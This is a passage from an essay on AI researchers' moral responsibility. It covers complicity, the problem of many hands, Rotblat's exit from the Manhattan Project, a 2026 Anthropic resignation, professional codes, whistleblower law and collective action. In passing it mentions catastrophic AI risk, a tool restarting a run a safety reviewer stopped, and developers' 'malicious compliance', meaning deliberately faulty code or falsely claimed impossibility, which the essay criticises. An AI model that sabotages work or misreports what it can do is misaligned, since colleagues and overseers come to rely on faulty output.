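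Kutz concludes that people can be accountable for more than the difference they make. On his view, someone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is complicit in it, and so accountable for it, even if the group didn't need her. She takes part if she intends her work as a contribution to what the group is doing. The navigator on a bombing raid takes part even if he never touches a bomb and would have preferred another target.

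Suppose a researcher writes code that spreads a training run over thousands of chips, knowing that the run will produce a frontier model and intending to help produce it. If making that model is wrong, she is complicit, even if three colleagues could have written the same code and even if she hopes no harm will come of it.

Kutz's account can't settle whether making the model is wrong. It also doesn't measure exactly how much the researcher has to answer for, which on his view varies with her role and with who is holding her to account. The case of a safety tester at the same laboratory raises another difficulty. The tester is helping to build the model if that is the group's project, but she is helping with something better if the project is to keep the model under control. The staff may disagree about which description is accurate.

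Complicity also fits displacement poorly. A clerk may lose her job because dozens of companies separately automate office work, but those companies have no common project for anyone to take part in. Kutz discusses harms that unconnected people cause together, such as environmental damage, and finds a weaker kind of accountability in such cases.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees do without the shared project. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), they address the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people each contributed a little. They make a person responsible for an outcome if she meets three conditions:

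1. She can plan, act on her intentions and tell right from wrong.
2. Her action was a cause of the outcome, by the test of sufficient sets used for the two gunmen.
3. She had a reasonable opportunity to do something else that would have made her less likely to be a cause.

Under the last condition, being unable to prevent an outcome doesn't excuse someone who could have avoided contributing to it. C was waiting to kill the man, so A couldn't save him but could easily have avoided killing him.

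Suppose a criminal shuts down a hospital's computers using the model that the researcher helped to train. Her code was a necessary part of what produced the model, and the model was a necessary part of the attack. She could have declined the task or worked elsewhere, which would have made her much less likely to contribute. On this account, she shares responsibility for the shutdown even if someone else would have written the code.

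Braham and van Hees leave room for argument about what counts as a reasonable opportunity. George could plead that his children needed the money. A researcher whose right to stay in the country depends on her job might say something similar, but many of her colleagues could find other well-paid work within weeks. Being responsible for an outcome also doesn't necessarily mean being to blame for it. If the model had helped to find a cure, she would share responsibility for that under the same three conditions.

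Their account and Kutz's give different answers in some cases:

| Case | Kutz | Braham and van Hees |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's code trains the model | Complicit, if making the model is wrong | Responsible, if she could reasonably have declined |
| A colleague writes code for the same run, but the team drops it before the run starts | Complicit in the same way | Not responsible through that code, because it caused nothing |
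| The run uses free software by an outsider who knows nothing about it | Not complicit | Depends on whether she had a reasonable way to avoid contributing |

Someone deciding whether to take a job will find Kutz's account more useful, because she knows which project she is joining but can't know whether the team will keep her code.

Forge offers a simpler rule in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, an essay about weapons designers. Forge argues that someone who knowingly supplies the means to harm people also does wrong, unless harming them is justified, even if nobody gets hurt in her laboratory. The rule fits weapons well because everyone knows what they are for. Both hospitals and hackers can use training code, so an AI researcher can more plausibly deny that she knowingly provides the means to harm. Her denial is less plausible if she herself thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe.

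Forge also warns that designs outlast the emergency that seemed to justify them. A scientist may design a weapon to defend her country and later see an aggressor use it. The same could happen to methods of automating research that a laboratory developed only to stay ahead of a rival.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the wartime American and British effort to build an atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one first. In a passage Miller (2005) quotes, he recalls convincing himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using such a bomb only by having their own and threatening to retaliate. He never intended the Allies to drop it.

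*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay on leaving the project, describes how he lost this reason. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at the home of the British physicist James Chadwick that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were allies at the time, and thousands of them were dying every day in the war against Germany. Niels Bohr also talked to Rotblat about the arms race he foresaw between East and West. Towards the end of the year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

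Before Rotblat left, security agents produced a dossier accusing him of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that they had invented conversations. Their chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

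Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had joined for fear of a German bomb didn't leave too. Most often, they told him they were curious to see whether the theory worked, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others were prepared to wait until the war with Japan ended, because the bomb might save American lives by ending it sooner. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these scientists were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

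Rotblat listed several reasons scientists stayed on the Manhattan Project, but the belief that someone else would have done the work was not among them. Curiosity and the hope of ending the war were mostly reasons to put off the moral question, and by the time peace came, the United States had dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities.

Holdren writes in *Retrospective*, an obituary in Science, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. His departure had no visible effect on the project, and it could hardly have persuaded his colleagues, since he wasn't allowed to explain it. Protest from those who stayed had no more effect. Forge recounts that Leo Szilard, who had done as much as anyone to start the project, joined others in June 1945 in proposing a demonstration of the bomb on an uninhabited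 island, but the authorities ignored them.

Rotblat is a less clear example of refusal than he first appears, because he joined a race and left when he learned that the other side had given up. Forty years later he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation. His example is most uncomfortable for people who join a project because of a particular rival and stay after that rival has dropped out.

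### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, while its rivals were still in the race. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* reports that he had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two. He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

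Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes a post on X in which Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI haven't taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic understand it well, he said, but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves despite the risk. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

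Coxon told Axios he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would have to, because companies under pressure to race end up skipping oversight steps. He also thought fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. His objection depends on the conditions in which companies do the work. The Straits Times reports that he believes no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. George, by contrast, would presumably object to chemical weapons even under good government supervision.

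Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

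In a reply quoted by Hindustan Times, Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the risk but doesn't address his question about "it's happening anyway". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* presents the two men as reaching opposite verdicts on the same reasoning, with Coxon deciding that fear of rivals was no longer a good enough reason to carry on and Hubinger deciding that it was. This contrast may be too simple, because they did different work. Coxon helped make models more capable, while Hubinger looks for ways in which Anthropic's safety methods could fail. Someone could think it wrong to do pretraining for a company in a race and still think it right to test that company's models.

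Elon Musk has given Coxon's question a blunter answer. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, quotes him as saying in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was happening whether he did it or not. He said he could be a spectator or a participant, and preferred to be a participant. On Kutz's account, choosing to participate makes him accountable. Musk's two options also leave out opposing the work from outside, which is what Coxon did next. News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reports that Coxon argued before the New York City Council on 5 October that some kind of slowdown at the frontier may be necessary.

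### Clean hands at other people's expense

When George refuses, he keeps out of weapons research, but his rival may finish the weapons sooner and more people may die. This is the heartlessness Smart had in mind. Critics of refusal say George is protecting his conscience and letting strangers suffer the consequences.

With AI, refusing could do enormous harm. In a world of about eight billion people, safety work that lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by just 0.0001 percentage points saves 8,000 lives on average, and a researcher's wish to avoid complicity seems a poor reason to give that up. But if her training code raises the chance by the same amount, it causes 8,000 deaths on average. Nobody can measure effects this small, so she may not know whether her work saves lives or causes deaths. The objection is serious for a safety researcher with good evidence that her work helps, but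 much less so for someone like Coxon.

The objection that refusing harms other people is hard to combine with the excuse that someone else would do the work. If a replacement would write the same code equally well, a researcher's refusal leaves only her worse off. If other people would be worse off without her, she isn't fully replaceable, and she can't also say that her presence makes no difference. She could claim to be replaceable as a programmer but not as someone who urges caution. The strength of that argument depends on how often anyone listens to her and how much of her week she spends programming.

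Williams discussed the charge of self-indulgence again in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*. A person might refuse to make weapons because he cares about what they do to people, or because he likes to think of himself as someone who refuses. Williams accepts that the second motive is self-indulgent, but George seems to be moved by the first.

What people do after they leave is some evidence of which motive they had. Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. Coxon's record is shorter and more mixed. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that in November he called his remaining OpenAI shares "blood money" but said he liked money. After people ridiculed him, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations. This may count against him, but it doesn't affect whether he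 was right to stop building the models.

A related complaint is that refusal alone solves nothing. Forlini (2026), a Fortune reporter, wrote that Coxon had failed to say what people should do about the danger. That is a little unfair, since Coxon's post mentioned pacing agreements between American laboratories and a possible temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He didn't explain how to bring either about, but a person can have good reason to stop doing something without knowing how to make others stop.

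### Researchers who deny that the work is wrong

George already believes that chemical weapons are wrong, and Kutz's airmen are complicit in wrongdoing only if the bombing was wrong. These arguments don't show that building frontier models is wrong. Many of Jasmine Sun's interviewees, like the founders of Mechanize, think the benefits are worth the harm, so Coxon's appeal may sound to them like asking a chemist to stop developing a vaccine.

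The refusal view has more force against people who already accept part of the case for it. Joe Carlsmith, for example, accepts that only the threat of someone else building superintelligence could now justify the danger. He can add that his own job is to make the models behave better. A colleague in pretraining who shares his view of the danger can appeal only to what rivals would do, and the example of C, the gunman in reserve, shows that this excuses little by itself.

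A researcher may also concede much of the case against the work by estimating its risk. If Anyone Builds It notes that bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Hubinger's estimate is more than 10,000 times as high, covers a period one-fifth as long, and applies to everyone alive. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten, but normally only if the patient consents and would be worse off without it. People who object to imposing deadly risks on others without their consent can therefore think the work is wrong even if they expect it to turn out well.

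The researcher could reply that the risk comes from her rivals and would exist without her. This is the replacement argument again, which A could also have made about the man C was waiting to shoot. She would do better to dispute the estimate of extinction risk. The Next Web points out that Hubinger gave a personal estimate of something unprecedented, and that plenty of serious researchers put the chance far lower, some at effectively zero. If she agrees with them, she has no reason to refuse on account of extinction. Changing her mind would take evidence about AI that the systems are dangerous, which a theory of complicity can't provide.

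## What professional ethics asks of an AI researcher

Even a researcher who thinks the danger of extinction is close to zero may have duties that don't depend on her estimate. An engineer who feels sure a bridge will hold must still do the calculations. Professional ethics consists of duties like this, which people take on when they enter an occupation.

### Duty, conviction and instruction

George's objection to chemical weapons was a private conviction that bound only him, so his rival could take the job with a clear conscience. An employer's instruction binds only that employer's staff, and only until the employer changes it. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, Microsoft adopted six principles for responsible AI and then violated most of them when competition intensified. Anthropic's pledge to pause was also a rule that a company made for itself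 and could withdraw.

A professional duty binds everyone who does a certain kind of work, whoever employs them. If a hospital manager tells a surgeon to operate on a competent adult who has said no, the surgeon must refuse, and so must any other surgeon the manager asks. When a whole profession keeps such a duty, the replacement argument, that someone else would do the work anyway, is false. It isn't clear that AI researchers have a duty of this kind.

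### What the ACM and the IEEE ask

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for people who work in computing, replaced its 1992 code of ethics in 2018, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a much shorter code of ten clauses.

| Subject | ACM | IEEE |
|---|---|---|
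| Public good | Contribute to human well-being (1.1); leaders must make the public good the central concern (3.1) | Hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount (1) |
| Avoiding harm | Avoid harm, and undo or reduce any harm done by accident (1.2) | Avoid injuring others by false or malicious actions (9) |
| Reporting risks | Report signs of risk; if leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to blow the whistle (1.2) | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment (1) |
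| Refusing work | Let one's own ethical judgement decide whether to take an assignment (2.6) | Take on only work one is qualified for, or be open about one's limits (6) |
| Displaced workers | No clause | No clause |
| Competitive pressure | No clause | No clause |

Clause 1.2 of the ACM's code of ethics requires people who cause harm while carrying out an assigned task to put it right as far as they can. An engineer whose tool restarted a run that a safety reviewer had stopped would have to help repair any resulting harm, even if her manager had told her to ship the tool.

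Clause 2.5 of the ACM code is the most relevant to frontier AI. Under it, developers should take extraordinary care with machine learning, and if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should either reassess those risks frequently or not deploy the system. A laboratory could argue that it meets this standard by testing every new model, but the code doesn't specify how good the tests must be, and Anthropic has admitted that its own test results can be ambiguous.

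Clause 2.6 gives individuals broad freedom to refuse work, but it leaves the decision to their private convictions. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and Evan Hubinger stayed, and both complied with the clause because each used his own ethical judgement.

Neither the IEEE nor the ACM mentions people who lose their jobs to a machine. The IEEE forbids injuring someone's employment, but only by false or malicious acts, and building a working research agent is neither. The ACM defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones, which is broad enough to include losing a job. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* quotes its rule that when interests conflict, the needs of "those less advantaged" deserve more attention and priority. This would favour a dismissed clerk over a shareholder. The rule is less clear if the same system gives cheap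 medical advice to people much poorer than the clerk, and the ACM doesn't explain whether priority means delay, compensation or only a longer discussion.

Neither code mentions competitive pressure, so a researcher can't cite either to justify cutting a test because a rival is close behind. But she can say that she is minimising harm by helping a careful laboratory finish first, and nothing in the codes shows that she is wrong. The codes therefore do little to resolve the disagreement between those who join laboratories and those who refuse.

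### Licences and the power to strike someone off

Tricia Griffin studies the ethics of AI developers. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she asks why society doesn't treat developers like doctors and lawyers, since the public depends just as heavily on their work and can't understand it. But people enter and leave AI development in very different ways than they do medicine and law.

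| | Doctors | Licensed engineers in the United States | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Medical degree, supervised training, examinations and a licence | Usually an accredited degree, two examinations and about four years' experience | A job offer |
| Who judges misconduct | A medical board or tribunal | A state board | The employer, and the ACM or IEEE if the researcher is a member |
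| Worst professional penalty | Loss of the right to practise | Loss of the right to approve plans and offer services to the public | Dismissal, or expulsion from a society she needn't have joined |

In 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. A change to the rods that held them up had doubled the load on a crucial joint, and nobody at the engineering firm had checked it. Several companies had worked on the walkways, but the drawings carried one engineer's seal. Missouri revoked his licence and that of the engineer who had run the project. The engineer who sealed the drawings was answerable for them, so nobody had to work out what everyone had contributed before finding someone responsible.

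Licensing can also make refusal effective. In 2007, North Carolina's medical board announced that it might discipline doctors who took part in executions. State law required a doctor to be present, and prison officials could no longer simply replace one who refused, because any replacement would risk the same penalty. The dispute helped to stop executions in the state for years. But in 2009 the state's supreme court ruled that the board had exceeded its powers, so a profession can resist its government only as far as the law allows.

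Engineering licensing would be hard to copy for AI. Most American engineers who work for manufacturers don't need a licence, because states commonly exempt staff who design their own company's products, and AI researchers would probably claim the same exemption. The organisation that sets American engineering examinations introduced one for software in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after it attracted 81 candidates in five sittings. The ACM had opposed licensing software engineers two decades earlier, arguing that it was premature and wouldn't make software more reliable.

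That objection is still a good one for frontier models. An examiner can test whether a candidate can calculate the load on a joint, but Hubinger says that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, so there is no agreed method to test candidates on. A board could still punish people who falsified results or hid a danger, because that doesn't require a solution to AI safety. But national boards would have no power over a laboratory abroad, and fear of foreign rivals is one of the main reasons people give for racing.

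A code of ethics that isn't backed by a licence has to work by persuasion, and the evidence that it does is poor. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short ethical dilemmas. They told some participants to consider the ACM's code and found no effect on their answers compared with a control group. A single instruction before a set of imaginary cases is a weak test of what years of professional training might do, but it is roughly how most programmers who encounter the code at all do so.

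A code of ethics may help people who already want to object. In Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, the ACM's president recalls a young programmer who read the 2018 code and said, "Now I know what to tell my boss". He could present a refusal as his profession's standard instead of a personal scruple, though his boss could still dismiss him. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a paper that calls this a social dilemma, because society would be best off if every developer behaved ethically, but any developer who does so may lose her job. The paper objects to arrangements that leave developers with this burden.

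### Many hands, and the excuses they allow

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about who is responsible for government policies. He argued that individual officials remain responsible for their own contributions, and he rejected blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole organisation as general solutions. He didn't think an official could escape blame merely by showing that someone else would have done the same.

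*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* describes two versions of the problem of shared responsibility. In the backward-looking version, something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible. In the forward-looking version, a group needs to act together. A laboratory can face both. After an accident, nobody may know whose decision mattered. Before it, each team may assume that another is checking whether the new research agent is safe, as happens when a company keeps its ethics reviewers but stops listening to them.

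Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that between 1985 and 1987 gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, several of whom died. The causes included faulty software, poor testing and the manufacturer's overconfidence, so no single person's mistake explained the deaths. She named three further obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while denying liability for what it does.

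More people also contribute to software than to most products, because developers build it from parts that strangers wrote. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports discussions with 27 AI engineers in industry, open source and academia about the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. Many thought that answering these questions was beyond their power, abilities or responsibility. Some may have been right about their power, because someone who writes a general component often can't know what others will build with it.

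If an AI agent writes the research code that ten engineers used to write and one person approves it, fewer people are involved, so it should be easier to say whose decision it was. But the approver may not be able to read all the code. She would then resemble the engineer who sealed the Hyatt drawings without checking the joint, except that nobody could have checked so much work in the time available. In that case, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided how much code one person should approve.

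*Excuses, excuses* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2025) gives the fullest account of how developers excuse themselves. It is mainly a philosophical argument, and its evidence comes from existing studies in which developers discussed their moral agency. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025) reports that there were 12 of these studies, and lists the four excuses that Griffin, Green and Welie identify and their replies to them.

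| Excuse | What a developer might claim | The authors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | "I'm responsible only for the use I intended" | Anyone who can foresee misuse should at least design against it |
| Ignorance | "Nobody can predict how people will use it" | Developers choose and refine the data, so they are best placed to predict misuse |
| Compulsion | "The company told me to" | Developers often have discretion over details such as a model's settings and thresholds |
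| Inevitability | "Bias and job losses are the price of progress" | If a harm is certain, there is more reason to prepare for it |

The reply to the inevitability excuse works well for job losses. A laboratory that expects its agents to replace the night staff can warn, retrain or pay those workers, and since it is certain the losses are coming, it has no excuse for being unprepared. But the reply doesn't show that the laboratory should stop building the agents. The reply to the ignorance excuse is also weaker for a frontier model than for, say, a system that scores loan applications, because a general model has far more possible uses and its developers regularly discover abilities they hadn't planned.

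Griffin and colleagues also asked what a developer needs to act as a moral agent, using a framework from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. She must see herself as more than her role, have a community that will question her choices, and work somewhere that lets her act on her conclusions. Many developers in the studies felt responsible for more than their job description, although some admitted they had never seriously thought about the effects of their code on society. They mainly lacked such a community and workplace. Griffin, who interviewed more than 40 developers for her doctorate, notes that at conferences developers examine one another's models for technical faults but seldom for ethical ones.

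The paper reinterprets existing studies, so it can show that developers use these excuses, but not how many do or whether people who worry about extinction use them differently. It also appeared in May 2025, before AI was doing most of the coding at Anthropic.

Some developers respond to an order they think unethical by deliberately writing bad code or claiming the task is technically impossible. Griffin calls this malicious compliance and sympathises with people who feel they have no alternative. Malicious compliance is much like George taking the weapons job to do it badly. It conflicts with the honesty that both codes require, and in AI it could be dangerous, since colleagues may rely on the sabotaged part without knowing it is faulty.

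### The executioner of Paris

A related but more respectable excuse than compulsion is that a person in an official role may do things that would be wrong for anyone else. Applbaum (1995), in *Professional Detachment*, tests this claim on Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson was appointed by Louis XVI, but during the Revolution he executed the king and then members of one defeated faction after another, often people who had recently given him orders.

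MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”* describes a debate that Applbaum imagines between the executioner Sanson and the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier. Mercier accuses Sanson of killing for money. Sanson answers that soldiers and doctors are paid too, and that he keeps to the high standards of his profession. He argues that courts decide who dies, and that an executioner who acted on his own opinions would replace the rule of law with his whims.

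Mercier objects that even if the law requires executions, it doesn't require anyone to become an executioner. Sanson replies that without him there would be vigilante justice. Many angry citizens would gladly have killed Robespierre, but only Sanson could do it as a lawful execution.

Mercier suggests that Sanson could at least refuse to execute the innocent. Sanson replies that if he refused some sentences, every sentence he carried out would become a killing he had personally chosen, and he would be a hired assassin. In his view, he can judge whether the role as a whole is worth having, but he can't pick among its tasks.

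An engineer at a laboratory can't use this argument. Declining to automate the safety reviews doesn't make the rest of her code sinister, and no court or elected body decides that a model should exist and appoints her to build it. Sanson's point applies better to an outside evaluator who tests models against published standards. If the evaluator disliked a company and failed its model even though it met the standards, nobody could trust her other verdicts. But even the evaluator could resign if the standards were a sham, just as Sanson concedes that he would quit if his work no longer kept order.

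In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) develops the argument as it applies to lawyers, business people and politicians. Using the example of a campaign strategist who smears an opponent, he lists pairs of claims that people easily confuse. One pair is "someone else will do it" and "someone else will do it even more viciously." Applbaum thinks the first may be true but justifies little. The second doesn't follow from the first, and he thinks it would justify a good deal if it were true but is false in the strategist's case.

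AI researchers often treat two different claims as if they were the same. The first, "OpenAI would hire someone else to write this," may be true and still excuse very little. The second, "A careless company would win, and more people would die," could excuse a lot, but it needs evidence about the company, the likely effect of the researcher's work and the size of the danger. Joe Carlsmith at least tries to argue for something like the second claim. Applbaum's verdict on political smears doesn't settle whether Carlsmith succeeds.

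Defenders of competitive roles also claim that good results follow when everyone plays a narrow part, as when sellers competing for customers bring down prices. Applbaum replies that they must show how this happens, and that even a well-designed system may permit things that people in it should not do. He writes, "Invisible hands don't violate people—people violate people." The first requirement is already hard to meet in AI, since in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team pursues its own advantage and the usual result is less safety.

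Applbaum concludes that roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. A surgeon may cut someone open because the patient has agreed and stands to benefit, and her job title alone would not permit it. Applbaum does allow that fair play can justify some harsh treatment among people who willingly benefit from the same game. This might justify a laboratory in poaching a rival's staff, but not in imposing risks on people who never joined the game, such as a clerk who loses her job or a child who would die in a catastrophe.

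His argument assumes that an action must be justifiable to each person it burdens, in terms that person could reasonably accept. He acknowledges that a straightforward utilitarian has no deep objection to a profession whose benefits at least equal its harms. On either view, a role does matter when it adds duties. A safety tester who notices a dangerous fault must report it because that is her job, while a visitor who saw the same screen might not understand it.

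### Legal protection for people who report dangers

Under both codes, people should report risks, but Griffin observes that whistleblowers often give up any future career in the field and a lot of money and prestige. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, reduces these losses for some whistleblowers. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

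| | SB 53 protects | SB 53 does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Other employees, and outside contractors |
| What they report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's own rules | Smaller dangers, lost jobs, or racing in general |
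| Whom they tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Journalists or the public |

A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but doesn't have to be right. If she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

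The law also forbids contracts that prevent these reports. That is a gain, because until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company and threatened to take equity from those who refused. But a promise not to criticise a company in the newspapers could still be enforceable.

SB 53's whistleblower protections would not have covered Coxon, both because he worked on pretraining rather than safety and because he made his complaint on X. Limiting the protections to safety staff is odd when AI systems do much of the research, because the engineer who supervises the agents may be the first to see one misbehave.

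An older California law fills part of this gap by protecting any employee who tells a manager or a public authority about what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the older law should protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports that her company is ignoring its framework. But if the company followed a weak framework, she would have no breach to report.

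Other lawmakers have written broader protections for whistleblowers. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects contractors, former staff and, in limited circumstances, people who go public. It applies to breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 also included contractors and former employees. It covered a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law.

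Legal protection for reporting a danger is different from legal protection for refusing to help create it. California employers cannot legally punish someone for refusing to take part in an illegal act, but building a more capable model is legal. If an engineer cites clause 2.6 of the ACM's code and declines to automate safety reviews, her employer can in most cases fire her and immediately give the task to someone else.

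## The view that the duty is to act together

A laboratory can easily replace one engineer who declines to automate its safety reviews, but it would struggle to replace all its engineers at once. Some people therefore think a researcher's main duty is to act with others. On this view, nobody can fairly expect her to stop alone, because she would give up her career while the work went on without her. She may keep building for now, but she owes a serious effort to change the conditions that make stopping such a sacrifice.

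### Iris Marion Young on structural injustice

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the best-known theory of this kind of duty, most fully in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy spends her savings on a car so she can live farther from work, and then can't afford the deposit on a new flat. She and her children face homelessness, although the developer, the landlords and her employer have all obeyed the law. Young calls this structural injustice because it results from many people following accepted rules, with no single wrongdoer.

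In Young's account, everyone whose actions help produce a structural injustice shares a responsibility to change the rules and habits behind it. Taking part doesn't by itself make them blameworthy, and they can meet the responsibility only by organising with others. Courts usually assign responsibility differently, by looking back for someone to blame and clearing everyone else once they find a culprit. She thinks this works for ordinary crimes but not for cases like Sandy's.

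Nobody can work on every injustice they contribute to, so Young suggests four tests for deciding what each person should do. The tests are easy to apply to AI, though she didn't write about it.

| Test | Chief scientist of a laboratory | Junior engineer on a work visa | Clerk whose job the models may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power: how much can she influence what happens? | Helps decide which models the company trains | Influences her own team's tools | Very little alone |
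| Privilege: how much does she gain, and could she afford a change? | Gains a fortune and could afford to lose some of it | Earns a high salary but might have to leave the country | Gains little |
| Interest: does she have a stake in change? | Shares the danger, but owns shares | Shares the danger and may lose her own job | Has a great deal to lose |
| Collective ability: can she use a group that already exists? | Has a company behind her and knows her counterparts elsewhere | Has colleagues and perhaps a professional society | May have a union |

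Young thought that victims share the responsibility too, because they have the strongest interest in change and often understand the problem best. Her theory need only require the clerk to vote or join a campaign, so asking her to help fix an industry she never joined is less harsh than it may seem. The theory requires far more of the chief scientist, so an effort that would be enough from the engineer may be far too little from her.

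AI is an imperfect example of structural injustice, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and several of the people who run them have said publicly that the danger is serious. Young kept ordinary blame for cases with identifiable wrongdoers, so her theory doesn't rule out the arguments from complicity. In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum doubted that Young could keep blame out of her account of structural injustice. Nussbaum argued that if people have a responsibility to act and do nothing for years, others may reasonably blame them.

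### "Right to Warn" and "Pacing the Frontier"

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the "Right to Warn" letter, six of them anonymously. The Hill quotes their argument that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements kept them silent. They wanted companies to allow criticism about risks, but did not ask them to slow down. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they also wanted companies to protect critics from retaliation.

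Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees later signed a letter about military uses of AI. They accused the US government of dividing the companies by making each one fear that the others would give in. They replied that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). In a stag hunt, where each side wants to cooperate only if the other will, just learning what others want can change what people do.

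*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, had far more signatories. They warn that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Society may need a way to gain time, but every company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

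A saved copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), showed 1,134 signatories on that first day, 267 of them anonymous. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several of Anthropic's founders, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the effort.

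The signatories asked for preparations that would make a slowdown possible later, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstates this request by describing them as urging the government to slow AI down. None of them promised to stop work, turn down a task or support a particular limit, and the statement doesn't define a level of danger at which pacing should begin.

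The modest wording helps explain why so many people signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world is in a deadly race and must coordinate to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The list is therefore good evidence that over a thousand insiders want the option to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use it.

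### Dario Amodei's three steps

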